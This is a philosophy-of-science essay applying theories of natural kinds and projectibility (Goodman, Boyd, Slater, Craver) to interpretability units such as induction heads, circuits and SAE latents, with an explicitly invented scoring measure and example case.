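Goodman's construction is easy to repeat inside a network. Suppose a language model has an induction head, H, and another head, K, that always attends to the previous word. We can then define a unit called the splice, which is H on every prompt on which anyone has tested H up to now and K on all others.

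Every result about H so far is also a result about the splice. Switching off H stopped the copying on the listed prompts, and on those prompts switching off the splice is the same operation. Attention patterns and all other measurements on those prompts are also the same for both. The two hypotheses make different predictions only for new prompts, where the splice hypothesis implies that switching off K will stop the copying.

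If a researcher ran the next prompt, the splice would almost certainly fail, and we can be confident of this beforehand. One reason, which also applies to less contrived units, is that the network has no access to the list. Its output depends on its weights and the prompt, not on whether anyone has tested that prompt. K could take over where the list ends only if the text of the unlisted prompts differed in some way that the network responds to.

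The other reason is statistical. If researchers draw their test prompts at random from a large fixed collection, the sample will probably resemble the collection in any respect specified before the draw. This doesn't support the splice, because nobody could have defined it until the sample existed. It also doesn't support conclusions about prompts outside the collection, so a random sample of short English sentences is no guide to long ones or to French.

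A definition that switches between components can be legitimate if the switch depends on something the network can respond to, such as the length of a text. Suppose all the listed prompts were under fifty words, and the model used H for short texts and K for long ones. Then "H on short texts and K on long ones" would be the better description, and a researcher who projected H to long texts would be wrong.

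Someone could also keep saving the splice by adding every prompt it fails on to the list. Researchers do something similar if they say that a circuit handles indirect objects, then exclude questions after it fails on questions, then exclude sentences with three names. Their claim then fits every test on record, but only because they revise it after each failure, so it doesn't predict what the circuit will do in new cases.

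### Naturalness as a matter of degree

In *Kinds, Projectibility and Explanation* (2005), Häggqvist proposed a view he called bare projectibilism. He denied that a kind is natural because of its microstructure, such as atomic number, or because of one of Boyd's causal mechanisms. His account doesn't appeal to explanation at all. He thought some properties may go together for no further reason, perhaps including those of the fundamental particles in physics.

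Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, updates this view. He argues that a theory of natural kinds should explain the contrast between water and an arbitrary category like things discovered on a Tuesday, without excluding categories that scientists legitimately use. Essentialism fails the second requirement because it excludes species. Bare projectibilism easily meets it, since almost every category supports some predictions, but this makes the contrast harder to explain. Valero answers that naturalness comes in degrees. Gold is more natural than tigers, tigers more than pets, and pets more than animals belonging to the emperor. Water and things discovered on a Tuesday are near opposite ends of this scale.

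A kind can be projectible because its generalisations are robust, meaning that they have few exceptions, or because it supports a large variety of them. Tigers support many generalisations about diet, speed and anatomy, most of which have exceptions, while electrons support very few, all without exception. Units in networks could differ in the same way. An attention head might copy names almost without fail and do nothing else, while a direction for French text might affect spelling, punctuation and choice of words, though not reliably. Valero doesn't say how to weigh robustness against variety, so we can't always use bare projectibilism to decide which of two units is more natural.

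Valero distinguishes how projectible a kind is from how much we know about it. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer had offered tennessine, element 117, as a natural kind that supports few inductions. When he made the argument, laboratories had produced only six atoms of it, and none lasted a second. Valero replies that this limits what we can measure, but not what is true of the element. For example, physicists have predicted a melting point between 350 and 550 °C and expect it to hold for every sample. Similarly, an SAE latent that is active on very few words might be highly projectible. A shortage of examples should make researchers less certain of its projectibility, but it isn't evidence that the projectibility is low.

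### A way to measure it

The measure in this section is this reference's own proposal, and the numbers are invented. Let U be a unit made of some number of components, and let P be a property that researchers found when they tested U on a sample of cases. Then

score(U, P) = r(U, P) − r₀(P),

where r(U, P) is the fraction of new cases in which P holds for U, and r₀(P) is the average of the same fraction over many groups with as many components as U, picked at random. If P holds for nearly any group of components, r₀ will be high and the score will be low.

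Suppose two researchers are studying the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle. One thinks the unit is three name-moving heads. The other thinks it is eight heads, those three plus five that detect and suppress the repeated name. They test whether switching off each unit at least halves the probability of the right name. For each unit, it does so in 190 of 200 sentences built from this one template.

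They then try 400 sentences with different wording. The property holds in 312 (78%) for the three-head unit and 340 (85%) for the eight-head unit. But switching off any eight heads does a lot of damage. Random groups of eight from the same layers have the property in 31% of the sentences, compared with 8% for random groups of three. Subtracting these rates gives scores of 0.70 for the three-head unit and 0.54 for the eight-head unit.

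New wording is only one way for a case to be new. The researchers could also keep the sentences and change the intervention, for instance by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from another sentence, if they had previously used average outputs. Or they could change the task, and use texts in which the model has to produce a name but no name occurs twice. The invented results might look like this:

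| What is new | Three heads | Random threes | Score | Eight heads | Random eights | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs (other wordings) | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Intervention | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Task | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

After subtracting the random rate, one could also reasonably divide by 1 − r₀ to get the fraction of the gap between the random rate and 1 that the unit closes. On new inputs, this gives 0.76 for the three heads and 0.78 for the eight, which reverses their order. On new interventions and new tasks, the three heads stay ahead on both calculations. I'd trust the ranking only because those two rows support it.

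Testing whether a finding carries over to a new model is harder, because the new model's heads have no labels matching them to the first model's. Deciding which three of them are "the same unit" is the sameness question, and someone has to answer it before computing a score. A fine-tuned copy is easier because its heads keep their positions and descend from the original's, a relation covered under homology.

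The measure can also apply to kinds of unit. If researchers have classed forty heads as induction heads, they can examine twenty, note what those have in common, and check how often it holds for the other twenty. They would then repeat this with randomly chosen sets of forty heads for comparison.

The splice scores about zero if K is a typical head, because its results on new prompts are K's results. But the measure doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. Once the researchers have tried 400 new sentences, those are tested cases too, and expecting the score to hold for the next 400 is another induction.

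### Circuits on new prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts built from one template, so an obvious test is to try new wordings. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) did this for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. They repeated the correct name in the prompts too, so the accepted procedure, which suppresses the repeated name, should have failed. The circuit still worked, reusing all of its components and adding some connections between them. The set of components therefore projected to the new prompts better than the explanation of what those components do. Anyone who reports that a circuit "generalises" should say whether they mean the components or the explanation.

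Other evidence is less encouraging. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) as evidence that a circuit can work on the test set but be brittle on other inputs. The 2024 paper is mostly about interventions, however. It found that a circuit's score could change a great deal with small details of how researchers switched off the rest of the network, which is a failure in the second row of the table above.

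Joshi and colleagues also collect cases where findings about units other than circuits fail to carry over. A 2025 study found that a classifier trained on SAE latents can stop working when the kind of text changes. Edits to a model's stored facts can fail when someone paraphrases the question. Classifiers trained on different datasets to detect the same concept can find different directions, perhaps because the concept occupies a multidimensional region and each dataset brings out a different part of it. If so, the whole region should project better than any single direction.

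These results cover too few units and tasks to show whether circuits generally carry over to new prompts. The indirect-object circuit, one of the most carefully studied, did well on new inputs, but researchers may have studied it so much partly because it is unusually clean.

### Joshi and colleagues on why findings fail to carry over

Joshi and colleagues argue that many of these failures are predictable, because researchers make claims of a different type from their evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

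- On the lowest rung are associations. A researcher can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. It doesn't follow that the layer plays any part in the refusal, since something earlier in the network might affect both.
- On the middle rung are interventions. Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. It doesn't follow that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change would work against new ways of tricking the model.
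- On the highest rung are counterfactuals. For one particular prompt on which the model gave a harmful answer, a researcher asks whether a certain change would have made it refuse. An answer about that prompt doesn't extend to others without a model of how the parts interact.

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the researchers found that about half could be read as claims on a higher rung than their evidence. They had to decide which rung verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" implied, and authors may use these verbs loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous language than of mistaken findings.

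Evidence from the right rung can still fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that a given set of tests cannot tell apart an equivalence class. They call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values in other classes. The application to this case is not theirs, but in their terms "H does the copying" and "the splice does the copying" belong to one equivalence class until someone tests a prompt that isn't on the list. The tests so far are enough to identify what H does on the listed prompts, but not what stops copying on other prompts.

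Data narrow the set of hypotheses about a unit only if they vary in the right way. If cheerful texts in a training set are always about sport and gloomy ones always about politics, no amount of that data will distinguish a unit for mood from a unit for topic. Joshi and colleagues advise stating the quantity a study is meant to estimate, the interventions it allows, and the hypotheses it does not rule out. Researchers could then use Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability, which gives conditions for a causal effect measured in one population to hold in another, to work out which prompts a finding should extend to.

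The diagnosis is convincing, and it explains why collecting more prompts from the same template helps so little. It is less clear that the theory can make useful predictions, because applying it requires knowing how the new prompts differ from the old ones in ways that matter to the network, which is often what researchers are trying to find out. Joshi and colleagues mostly explain failures that others had already found, and they acknowledge that they leave testing the framework's predictions in advance to future work.

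### Is projectibility too cheap?

Many groupings support some predictions about new cases, even when they are not natural kinds. The philosopher P. D. Magnus makes this objection with jade, a name for two different minerals. Both are fairly hard, so we can predict that jade in general will be inedible and good for making stone tools, yet most philosophers deny that it is a natural kind. The problem is worse in networks. Switching off almost any ten heads in the later layers makes the model's predictions slightly worse on almost any text, so even an arbitrary group of heads can support a very reliable generalisation.

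Valero replies that the objection assumes a line between natural and non-natural kinds. His example is "fish", which once covered everything that lives in water, including whales and starfish, and which biologists now use for cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. The modern category supports more predictions, but the old one still supports some, for example that its members need water to survive, and it supports more than "wet creature" does. A theory that sorts kinds only into natural and non-natural will treat two of these three categories as equals, wherever it draws the line.

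This reply works well for comparing units, and subtracting the random rate removes the most trivial generalisations. It is less satisfying for someone asking whether a particular unit is real, since the answer will be a number. Valero would say there is no better question than the one this number answers. But an engineer deciding whether to rely on a unit needs a threshold, and bare projectibilism doesn't supply one.

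### Relative to which property?

Each score applies to one property of one unit, and a unit that scores well on one property may score badly on another. A head might attend to the right name in every new sentence while its effect on the output varies, because other heads sometimes do the same work. On new prompts, the indirect-object circuit used the same components but did not follow the accepted procedure.

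The deep-sea anglerfish *Linophryne arborifera* is an extreme example from biology. The males are about a fifth of the females' size, and biologists once mistook them for parasites on the females' bodies. Magnus says that we can learn so little about the whole species from one specimen that projectibility would give us no reason to recognise the species. Valero replies that Magnus is considering only the animals' bodies. Males and females share ancestry, habitat and some anatomy, and someone who identifies a specimen can infer how closely it is related to other fish.

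The reply works for the anglerfish because evolutionary history is clearly worth predicting. But if any property counts, a researcher can increase the variety of a unit's generalisations just by listing "changes the output by more than 1%", "changes the output by more than 1.1%", and so on. Khalidi says that members of a kind should share important properties, which he explains partly as properties that are projectible and enter into new generalisations. This rules out such a list, since its entries all follow from one fact. Researchers must still use some judgement about which generalisations are worth having.

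For networks, Joshi and colleagues make the more definite suggestion that the task should determine how finely a unit must be specified. Classifying texts into two groups requires only that the groups stay separable. Steering a model may require specifying the right region of activation space, and editing one stored fact requires specifying the individual element. A region could then be projectible enough for steering but useless for editing. I think the best response to the objection is to report a separate score for each combination of property and kind of new case, and to accept that some pairs of units will have no overall ranking.

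### Does it depend on our vocabulary?

The last objection is Goodman's riddle again. A score requires someone to name the unit and the property, and in a different vocabulary other things would look uniform. This is a practical problem in networks because one can rewrite activations in many ways. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two latents, one for speech and one for music. If the only aim is to reconstruct the activations, two blends of speech and music would work just as well in their place. Sparsity narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, as the SAEs trained from different seeds showed.

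Entrenchment is a weak defence here. The best-entrenched terms available to an interpretability researcher are ordinary human concepts, such as "French" or "honest", and preferring them would assume that networks divide things up as people do. Terms such as "induction head" are becoming entrenched, but their record covers only a few years and mostly models of one general design.

A better defence is that some vocabularies match how the network computes more closely than others. Each neuron applies its function f to its own sum, so replacing two neurons with blends of them generally produces a different network. The vocabulary of neurons therefore has some basis in the network's computation, even though many neurons are polysemantic. Attention heads have a similar basis. Directions in the list of numbers that the layers share have much less, because the architecture doesn't determine which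 set of directions to use. One could rotate the whole list, adjust the weights to match, and get very nearly the same network.

Researchers with different vocabularies can also test them against each other. Each can predict what the model will write after a specified change to its activations. They can describe that change as a list of numbers, so they don't need to agree on whether it concerned speech, music or a blend. Goodman's two speakers could likewise settle their dispute by looking at an emerald in 2030. Tests on networks are usually much easier to run, but researchers can't test some cases, such as inputs that nobody has thought of or models that nobody has trained yet. For those, they have to rely on a vocabulary's record so far, as Goodman said, or find out why certain properties go together.

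## Property clusters held together by a mechanism

Some properties regularly occur together, and knowing why helps us predict when they will continue to do so. Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, built a theory of natural kinds on this idea in a series of papers that began in 1988. He called these kinds homeostatic property clusters (HPCs), after homeostasis, the processes by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady.

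### Boyd's account

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, takes biological species as his main example. His account has five clauses, which we can try out on wolves:

1. The kind has a cluster of properties that often occur together. Most wolves hunt in packs, howl, have 42 teeth and give birth in spring.
2. One or more mechanisms bring about this co-occurrence. Wolves mate with other wolves, and the exchange of genes keeps them alike.
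3. No single property in the cluster is strictly necessary. A toothless wolf that hunts alone is still a wolf.
4. The kind can have vague edges. If a thing lacks some of the properties, or some of the mechanisms fail, there may be no fact about whether it belongs.
5. What justifies the kind is that it fits the causal structure of the world, which is why it supports induction and explanation. Boyd calls this fit accommodation.

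Before Boyd, philosophers had discussed clusters mostly as a point about words. Games, for example, may share no single property, and we call them all games because of how we use the term. Ian Hacking argued that such clusters are not natural kinds, because people, not nature, group their members. Boyd replies with his second clause. Causes such as interbreeding unify a species, and scientists have to discover which properties and causes matter, and how much.

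Boyd regards the vague boundaries of property-cluster kinds as a merit. Dogs descend from wolves, so there must have been populations that were neither clearly wolves nor clearly something else. A biologist could draw a sharp line through them, but it would hide the fact that new species form through intermediate populations.

Boyd's argument for accommodation goes back to John Locke, who thought we sort substances by lists of observable qualities that we choose ourselves. If gold dissolves in mercury because of its inner structure, we can expect a new sample to dissolve only if it probably has the same structure, and a list we made up gives us no reason to think it does. Even a guess about the new sample therefore requires categories shaped partly by nature. How much nature must shape a category depends on its use. Boyd expects the definition of "gene" to contain little convention and the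 definition of "fish fork" to be almost entirely conventional. "Legally married in New York State" falls in between, since it depends both on consent, which psychologists can study, and on who counts as properly ordained clergy.

In the 1991 paper, Boyd says only that a number of scientifically important kinds are property clusters held together by a mechanism. Later writers often treated the account as a definition of natural kinds in general, and Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that this popular version differs from Boyd's own. On Magnus's reading, some natural kinds consist of property clusters, but that is not what makes them natural kinds. The restriction matters for fundamental particles, whose properties, as Häggqvist suggested, may go together for no further reason. So a network unit that failed Boyd's test might still be natural in some other way.

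### What could hold properties together in a network

Boyd does not discuss neural networks, and none of the interpretability papers below uses his account. This report applies his account to three candidate processes, each of which researchers have described for other purposes.

The wiring among components comes closest to a mechanism in the everyday sense. During a single run, one component writes output that another reads, and together they do something neither could do alone. A researcher can test whether this wiring holds a cluster of properties together by cutting the connection in the trained network and checking which properties disappear.

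A single change that training makes to the weights may produce several properties at once. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens for the induction head, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training in this setup keeps the weights inside a 19-dimensional region of the much larger space of possible weights. In their experiments, movement along only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's appearance. If these few shared directions of change produce all of the head's properties, that would explain why the properties appear together, at least in this simplified setting.

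Regularities in the data are the third candidate. A surname that has followed a first name once in an article will probably follow it again, and lines of code often repeat. A network that exploits such repetition makes fewer errors. Sean Trott argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) that tracking earlier sequences of tokens is an intuitive way to predict upcoming ones, which links the behavior of induction heads to the goal of training.

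These candidates are easy to confuse because all three could operate in one unit. When a network processes a text with no repeated words, the wiring of an induction head is still there, but the regularity that made it useful is missing. Repetitive data don't guarantee an induction head, because a network with only one layer of attention heads cannot form one. To separate the candidates, researchers would need to vary the data, the training procedure and the connections one at a time.

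None of them is homeostatic in quite the way a body is. A body that overheats starts to sweat, but nothing in a finished network restores a weight that someone has altered. If someone damaged a useful head during training, further training would probably repair it or move its function to other parts of the network. Once training stops, the properties stay together simply because the weights stay fixed.

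### How an induction head works

In the five-token prompt "Ada Pell sang . Ada" (assuming each word is one token), an induction head should make "Pell" a more likely continuation. To do this, it needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

At each position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there. This adds a sort of label to each position:

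| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ada | nothing, since no token comes before |
| 2 | Pell | "follows Ada" |
| 3 | sang | "follows Pell" |
| 4 | . | "follows sang" |
| 5 | Ada | "follows the full stop" |

The induction head, in a later layer, then does its work at position 5. Like every attention head, it computes a vector q (the query) for the position that is receiving information and a vector k (the key) for each position that could supply it. The share of attention that position i gives to position j, leaving out a scaling constant, is

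A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ),

where the sum runs over all positions up to i. In an induction head, the query at position 5 encodes "Ada", and the keys encode the labels. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, which carries "follows Ada". If the product were 5 there and 0 at the other four positions, position 2 would receive exp(5) / (exp(5) + 4), or about 97% of the attention.

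The head then copies information about the token at position 2 into position 5. This raises the logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) of "Pell". The head has completed the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B].

The order of the layers matters because, without the earlier head, position 2 would contain "Pell" but no information about "Ada", and the query would have nothing to match. This is why researchers at Anthropic found induction heads in models with two layers of attention heads but not in models with one. The procedure also works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, which a memorised table of common word pairs would not cover.

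### Which properties come together

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues admit that the group's earlier work was vague about the definition of induction heads. They had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and named the heads in that cluster. This nearly matches Boyd's first clause, though they don't mention him.

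"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) replaces the cluster with two requirements, tested on a random sequence of tokens shown twice in a row so that ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help. An induction head must show prefix matching, meaning that it attends to tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current token, and copying, meaning that its output raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The paper defines the heads by behaviour because analysing the weights directly is much harder in large models. Whether induction heads share any other properties is then an empirical question.

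"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed during a short period early on, which shows up as a bump in the curve of the model's error. In-context learning improved sharply in the same period. Here, in-context learning means that the model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near the beginning, measured as the average error on the 500th token minus the average error on the 50th. Changing the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time or not at all shifted the improvement in in-context learning to match.

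According to Trott, induction heads in different models seem to meet the same functional definition, develop along similar paths in training, work with a previous-token head, and sit at similar relative depths. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads also complete looser patterns, where the earlier pair only resembles the current one.

Removing the heads gives more direct evidence of what they do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on synthetic sequences that they could predict only by learning from the prompt, with the outputs of all the induction heads set to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had small or negligible effects in all three.

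The wiring between the two heads explains only part of this cluster. It accounts for the attention pattern and the copying, and it implies that an induction head cannot be in the first layer. It doesn't explain why the heads appear when they do or why their relative depth is similar in different models. Training pressure is a better candidate for explaining the timing.

This affects how we should read the link between induction heads and in-context learning. The heads might appear at the same time as the improvement in in-context learning because they cause it, or because the same stage of training produces both. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads form doesn't fully separate these explanations, since the change might affect both directly. Removing heads from a trained model does separate them, and Olsson and colleagues did this for small models. For large models their evidence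 was mostly correlational, and they rate it as only "medium" support for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

### Which properties come apart

Boyd's account allows exceptions, but it matters which properties turn up alone and how often:

- Copying occurs without prefix matching. The name-moving heads in the indirect-object circuit copy "Mary" when the current token is "to", although "to" did not precede "Mary" earlier in the sentence.
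- The time of emergence is not special to induction heads. Trott measured heads that attend to the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, and they appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. He cites research in which several other specialised circuits begin to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens.
- Relative depth is shared by every other head in the same layer, whatever it does.
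- Some learning from the prompt survives without induction heads, as the model with 3 billion parameters shows.

A head could also attend in the right way and then fail to copy. The 2022 definition excludes such heads, so a survey that uses it would not measure how common they are.

Only some of the properties that occur together in induction heads are therefore informative. Learning that a head matches prefixes and has a previous-token head feeding it should make us fairly confident that it copies, but learning that it formed after 2 billion tokens and sits in a middle layer tells us almost nothing about its function. Boyd's account can accept this difference, since he leaves it to investigation how much each property counts.

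The two-part definition also looks stricter than Boyd would want, since researchers have to choose a cut-off for each part. Boyd would presumably say that heads close to a cut-off are genuinely intermediate, like the populations between wolves and dogs. He could accept the cut-offs as a convenience, as long as nobody treated them as discovered boundaries. Change over time is another complication, because a head that now does induction did something else before the bump in the error curve and may change again.

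In-context learning is the most disputed member of the cluster. Trott reports a debate over how directly induction heads are involved in it, citing 2025 papers by Yin and Steinhardt and by Feucht and colleagues. The term's ambiguity leaves some room for disagreement. Olsson and colleagues measure how much the error falls as a text goes on, but many researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. A head could matter a great deal for repeated phrases and much less for translation. Better prediction of repeated phrases would lower the average error even then, so the overall score could improve without being evidence of how few-shot learning works.

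If induction heads turned out to have little to do with few-shot learning, they could still be a kind on Boyd's account. They would lose one property from the cluster but keep the attention pattern, the copying, the partner head and the wiring between the heads. Many people would, however, have less reason to care about the kind. The removal experiment does not settle whether induction heads matter for few-shot learning, because its synthetic sequences favor exactly the sort of prediction that induction is good at.

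### Slater's stable clusters

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, keeps Boyd's clusters but drops the requirement that a mechanism hold them together. He thinks a kind is useful for inference because its cluster is stable, and that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for that stability.

He argues that a mechanism is not enough, using the thermostat in his guest room as an example. The thermostat is a clear case of a homeostatic mechanism, but it will not keep the room warm if the wiring is faulty. He imagines building a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails, but then he has to ask what keeps the robot working. Eventually he needs a mechanism that is itself stable, so he concludes that stability is what matters. He also adopts an objection from the philosopher Carl Craver, that a theory which sorts kinds by their mechanisms needs a way to sort mechanisms into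 kinds.

Slater argues that mechanisms are unnecessary, using the example of two species of fruit fly that look almost identical but do not interbreed. Someone might reasonably treat their whole genus as a natural kind, yet gene exchange cannot be keeping the two species alike. Their similarity comes partly from common ancestry, and it has lasted because little has disturbed it. Slater calls such traits "frozen accidents", a phrase he borrows from Francis Crick. In some species, natural selection is even making the members less alike, but slowly enough that an ecologist or a doctor can ignore it.

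Slater's positive proposal distinguishes two sorts of stability. A cluster is instance-stable if a thing that has the properties tends to keep them. He rejects this as a criterion, partly because things can change kind easily and partly because it does not let us infer some of the properties from the others. He instead requires cliquish stability, which does allow that inference. Similarly, if Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim always go around together, then seeing the first three at the mall is good evidence that Sarah and Tim are there too, however briefly they stay.

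More exactly, let φ be a cluster of properties, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be smaller groups of properties within it. Then φ is cliquishly stable if, for any object x and for many of the smaller groups,

p □→ (([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ …).

Here [φ]x means that x has many, but not necessarily all, of the properties in φ. The double arrow means "makes probable", and p □→ means "if p had been the case, it would still be true that". The supposition p can be anything relevant to the inquiry that fits the laws of nature and the probabilities in the formula. The formula must also hold if we add further suppositions to p. A heart specialist, for example, needs generalisations that would still hold if the patient had received the drug earlier, but it doesn't matter to her whether they would hold if humans had evolved differently.

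This asks for more than the bare projectibilism that Häggqvist proposed, because some properties of a thing must be evidence for several others.

His frozen accidents have a close counterpart in trained networks, though he doesn't discuss networks. After training, an induction head keeps its wiring for the same reason a fossil keeps its shape. Nothing changes it, so no active process is needed to hold its properties together. Boyd's defenders could correctly answer that the wiring still explains why prefix matching and copying occur in the same head, but the word "homeostatic" probably adds nothing to that explanation.

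The difference between the two accounts may also be smaller than Slater suggests. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, point out that by 1999 Boyd had accepted that the properties of some HPC kinds cluster without any homeostatic mechanism. Slater agrees that looking for mechanisms is often a good way to find out whether a cluster is stable, but he rejects making them part of the definition.

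### What goes missing without a mechanism

Onishi and Serpico argue that Slater's account fails to describe what makes kinds suitable for induction, which is what he designed it to do. Their main example is the young planthopper, an insect with tiny interlocking gears that keep its hind legs in time when it jumps. Biologists who discovered the gears in one specimen could reasonably expect to find them in others, because something so intricate is unlikely to be an accident. There must be some genetic, developmental or selective reason for it, which other members of the kind should share. According to Onishi and Serpico, a stable cluster of known properties does not support this expectation. Its stability means that those properties go together, but the gears were not among them.

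A defender of Slater could reply that biologists have found thousands of complicated structures in single specimens and then in the rest of the species, and that this record is itself a stable pattern that covers new structures. Onishi and Serpico consider a version of this reply, in which the stability belongs to a larger group such as the insects, and answer that it leaves open whether the new structure belongs to the known kind or marks out a new one. For planthoppers, I think the reply is stronger than they allow, because biology has such a long record. It is weaker for networks, where researchers have far fewer cases in which a property of one head or latent later turned up in all the others of its type.

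Their other objection is that members of one kind can have different properties in different conditions. Gold has different properties as a solid and as a liquid, and many insects have different properties as larvae and as adults. Slater could list one cluster for each condition, but he would need a reason to assign those clusters to one kind rather than several. Onishi and Serpico think the reason has to come from an underlying process that produces one cluster in one condition and another in the next. If Slater added such processes, his account would look much like the causal ones it was meant to replace.

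Because we know how induction heads are wired, we can predict properties that nobody listed when they named the kind. For instance, disabling the previous-token head should make the induction head lose its attention pattern, even though the induction head itself is unchanged. We can also say that a head is still an induction head while it processes a text with no repetitions, when it neither matches nor copies anything. Someone who knew only that matching and copying go together would have to say that the cluster was absent during that text, or add a rule about which texts count.

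### A latent with an unexplained cluster

Both accounts are harder to apply to SAE latents, because researchers often know what a latent responds to but not why. The case below is invented, and the application of Boyd, Slater, and Onishi and Serpico to it is original to this report.

Suppose researchers train 40 SAEs from different seeds on one layer of a language model. Many of the SAEs contain a latent that is active on units of measurement in ingredient lists, such as "grams", and that raises the probability of food words. Strangely, 29 of 32 such latents are also active on closing brackets in computer code, compared with 2% of latents in general. Conversely, nearly every latent that responds to brackets and raises the probability of food words also responds to units in ingredient lists.

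By Slater's standard this is a promising cluster. Some of the properties are good evidence for the others, and 2% is low enough that the agreement isn't trivial. The researchers would still have to check that the cluster holds under the changes they care about, such as a new sample of text or an SAE with twice as many latents. If it did, the latents would be a natural kind for their purposes, brackets included, even if no one knew why it held.

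Boyd's account leaves the question open. It requires that some mechanism produce the co-occurrence, but not that anyone know what it is. Ignorance therefore doesn't disqualify the latents, but it means that the researchers can't yet tell whether they have an HPC kind. They would need to consider several explanations:

- In the data, recipes on websites might often come with a machine-readable copy in which each quantity ends with a closing bracket. The network would then have learned something like "end of a quantity".
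- In the wiring, some later component might read the same direction in both contexts, for example to start the next item of a list.
- In the SAE's own training, a shortage of latents might have led it to use one latent for two unrelated patterns whose directions in the network lie close together.

If the SAE's training is responsible, a real mechanism produces the cluster in seed after seed, but it supports only a kind of SAE latent. The network itself would have two units, one for ingredients and one for brackets, and larger SAEs should separate them. Boyd's second clause is useful here because under it, researchers have to ask where the mechanism is, which Slater's account does not require.

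The other explanations make different predictions. If machine-readable recipes are responsible, the latent should be active on brackets after quantities and inactive on most other brackets, and it might respond to other punctuation in the same files. The cluster alone gave the researchers no reason to expect either result. Onishi and Serpico describe this loss, which is worse for an odd cluster than for a familiar one because background knowledge about recipes doesn't make brackets seem likely.

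Their point about change also applies. Suppose the company that made the model fine-tunes it for conversation, and afterward the latent still responds to ingredients but no longer to brackets. By Slater's standard, the researchers could conclude that they now have a smaller cluster, but not whether it is the same kind in a new condition. If they explained the original cluster by the machine-readable recipes, they might check whether the conversational training text contained any such files.

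Researchers cannot trace the causes of each of thousands of latents, so Slater's test is a sensible way to decide which ones deserve more work. The 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 are a possible starting point, since about half of the latents in a typical SAE reappeared in nearly all the others. That study matched latents by direction, however, and applying Slater's test would also require checking whether their other properties reappeared together. Anyone who plans to rely on a latent in untested conditions, such as in a fine-tuned model, has good reason to look for the mechanism as well.

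## Deciding when two mechanisms are the same

On Boyd's account, a mechanism holds the properties of a kind together, so two things belong to the same kind only if the same sort of mechanism is at work in both. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that facts about nature alone don't determine whether two mechanisms are of the same sort. He had biology and psychiatry in mind, but neural networks are a good test of his argument because researchers can inspect every connection in them.

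### Craver's argument

Craver takes a mechanism to be a set of parts and activities organised so that together they do something the parts could not do alone. His argument against Boyd runs roughly as follows:

1. If mechanisms fix kinds, scientists should revise their classifications to match the mechanisms. If schizophrenia turned out to have two mechanisms, they should split it into two disorders. If major and minor depression turned out to share one, they should lump them together.
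2. The resulting classification is objective only if it is an objective matter which mechanism defines a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where a mechanism begins and ends.
3. The purposes of investigators partly decide all of these.
4. The purposes of investigators therefore partly decide what the kinds are.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. According to Onishi and Serpico, one of Craver's grounds for it is that the causes and symptoms of some diseases do not match one to one. In HIV infection, different causes can lead to the same cluster of symptoms, while late syphilis can take quite different forms in different patients although the original cause is the same. Grouping diseases by origin therefore produces different kinds from grouping them by what is going wrong in the body now. A doctor may want the first grouping to prevent a disease and the second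 to treat it.

Whether two mechanisms are the same type depends on how much detail we include when we describe them. Petrol and diesel engines are the same type if we say only that burning fuel pushes a piston, but different types if we add that petrol engines have spark plugs and diesel engines don't.

A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, such as digestion, and its boundaries and parts depend on what we are trying to explain. Craver concludes that without purposes there is "no principle for dividing the organism into working parts".

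He concludes only that convention enters these decisions "partly but ineliminably", so they still depend a good deal on nature. He objects that Boyd's theory can't neutrally settle scientists' disagreements about kinds, because its answer depends on what each side wants the kinds for. This might not have bothered Boyd much, since Onishi and Serpico note that by 1999 he too accepted some dependence on interests.

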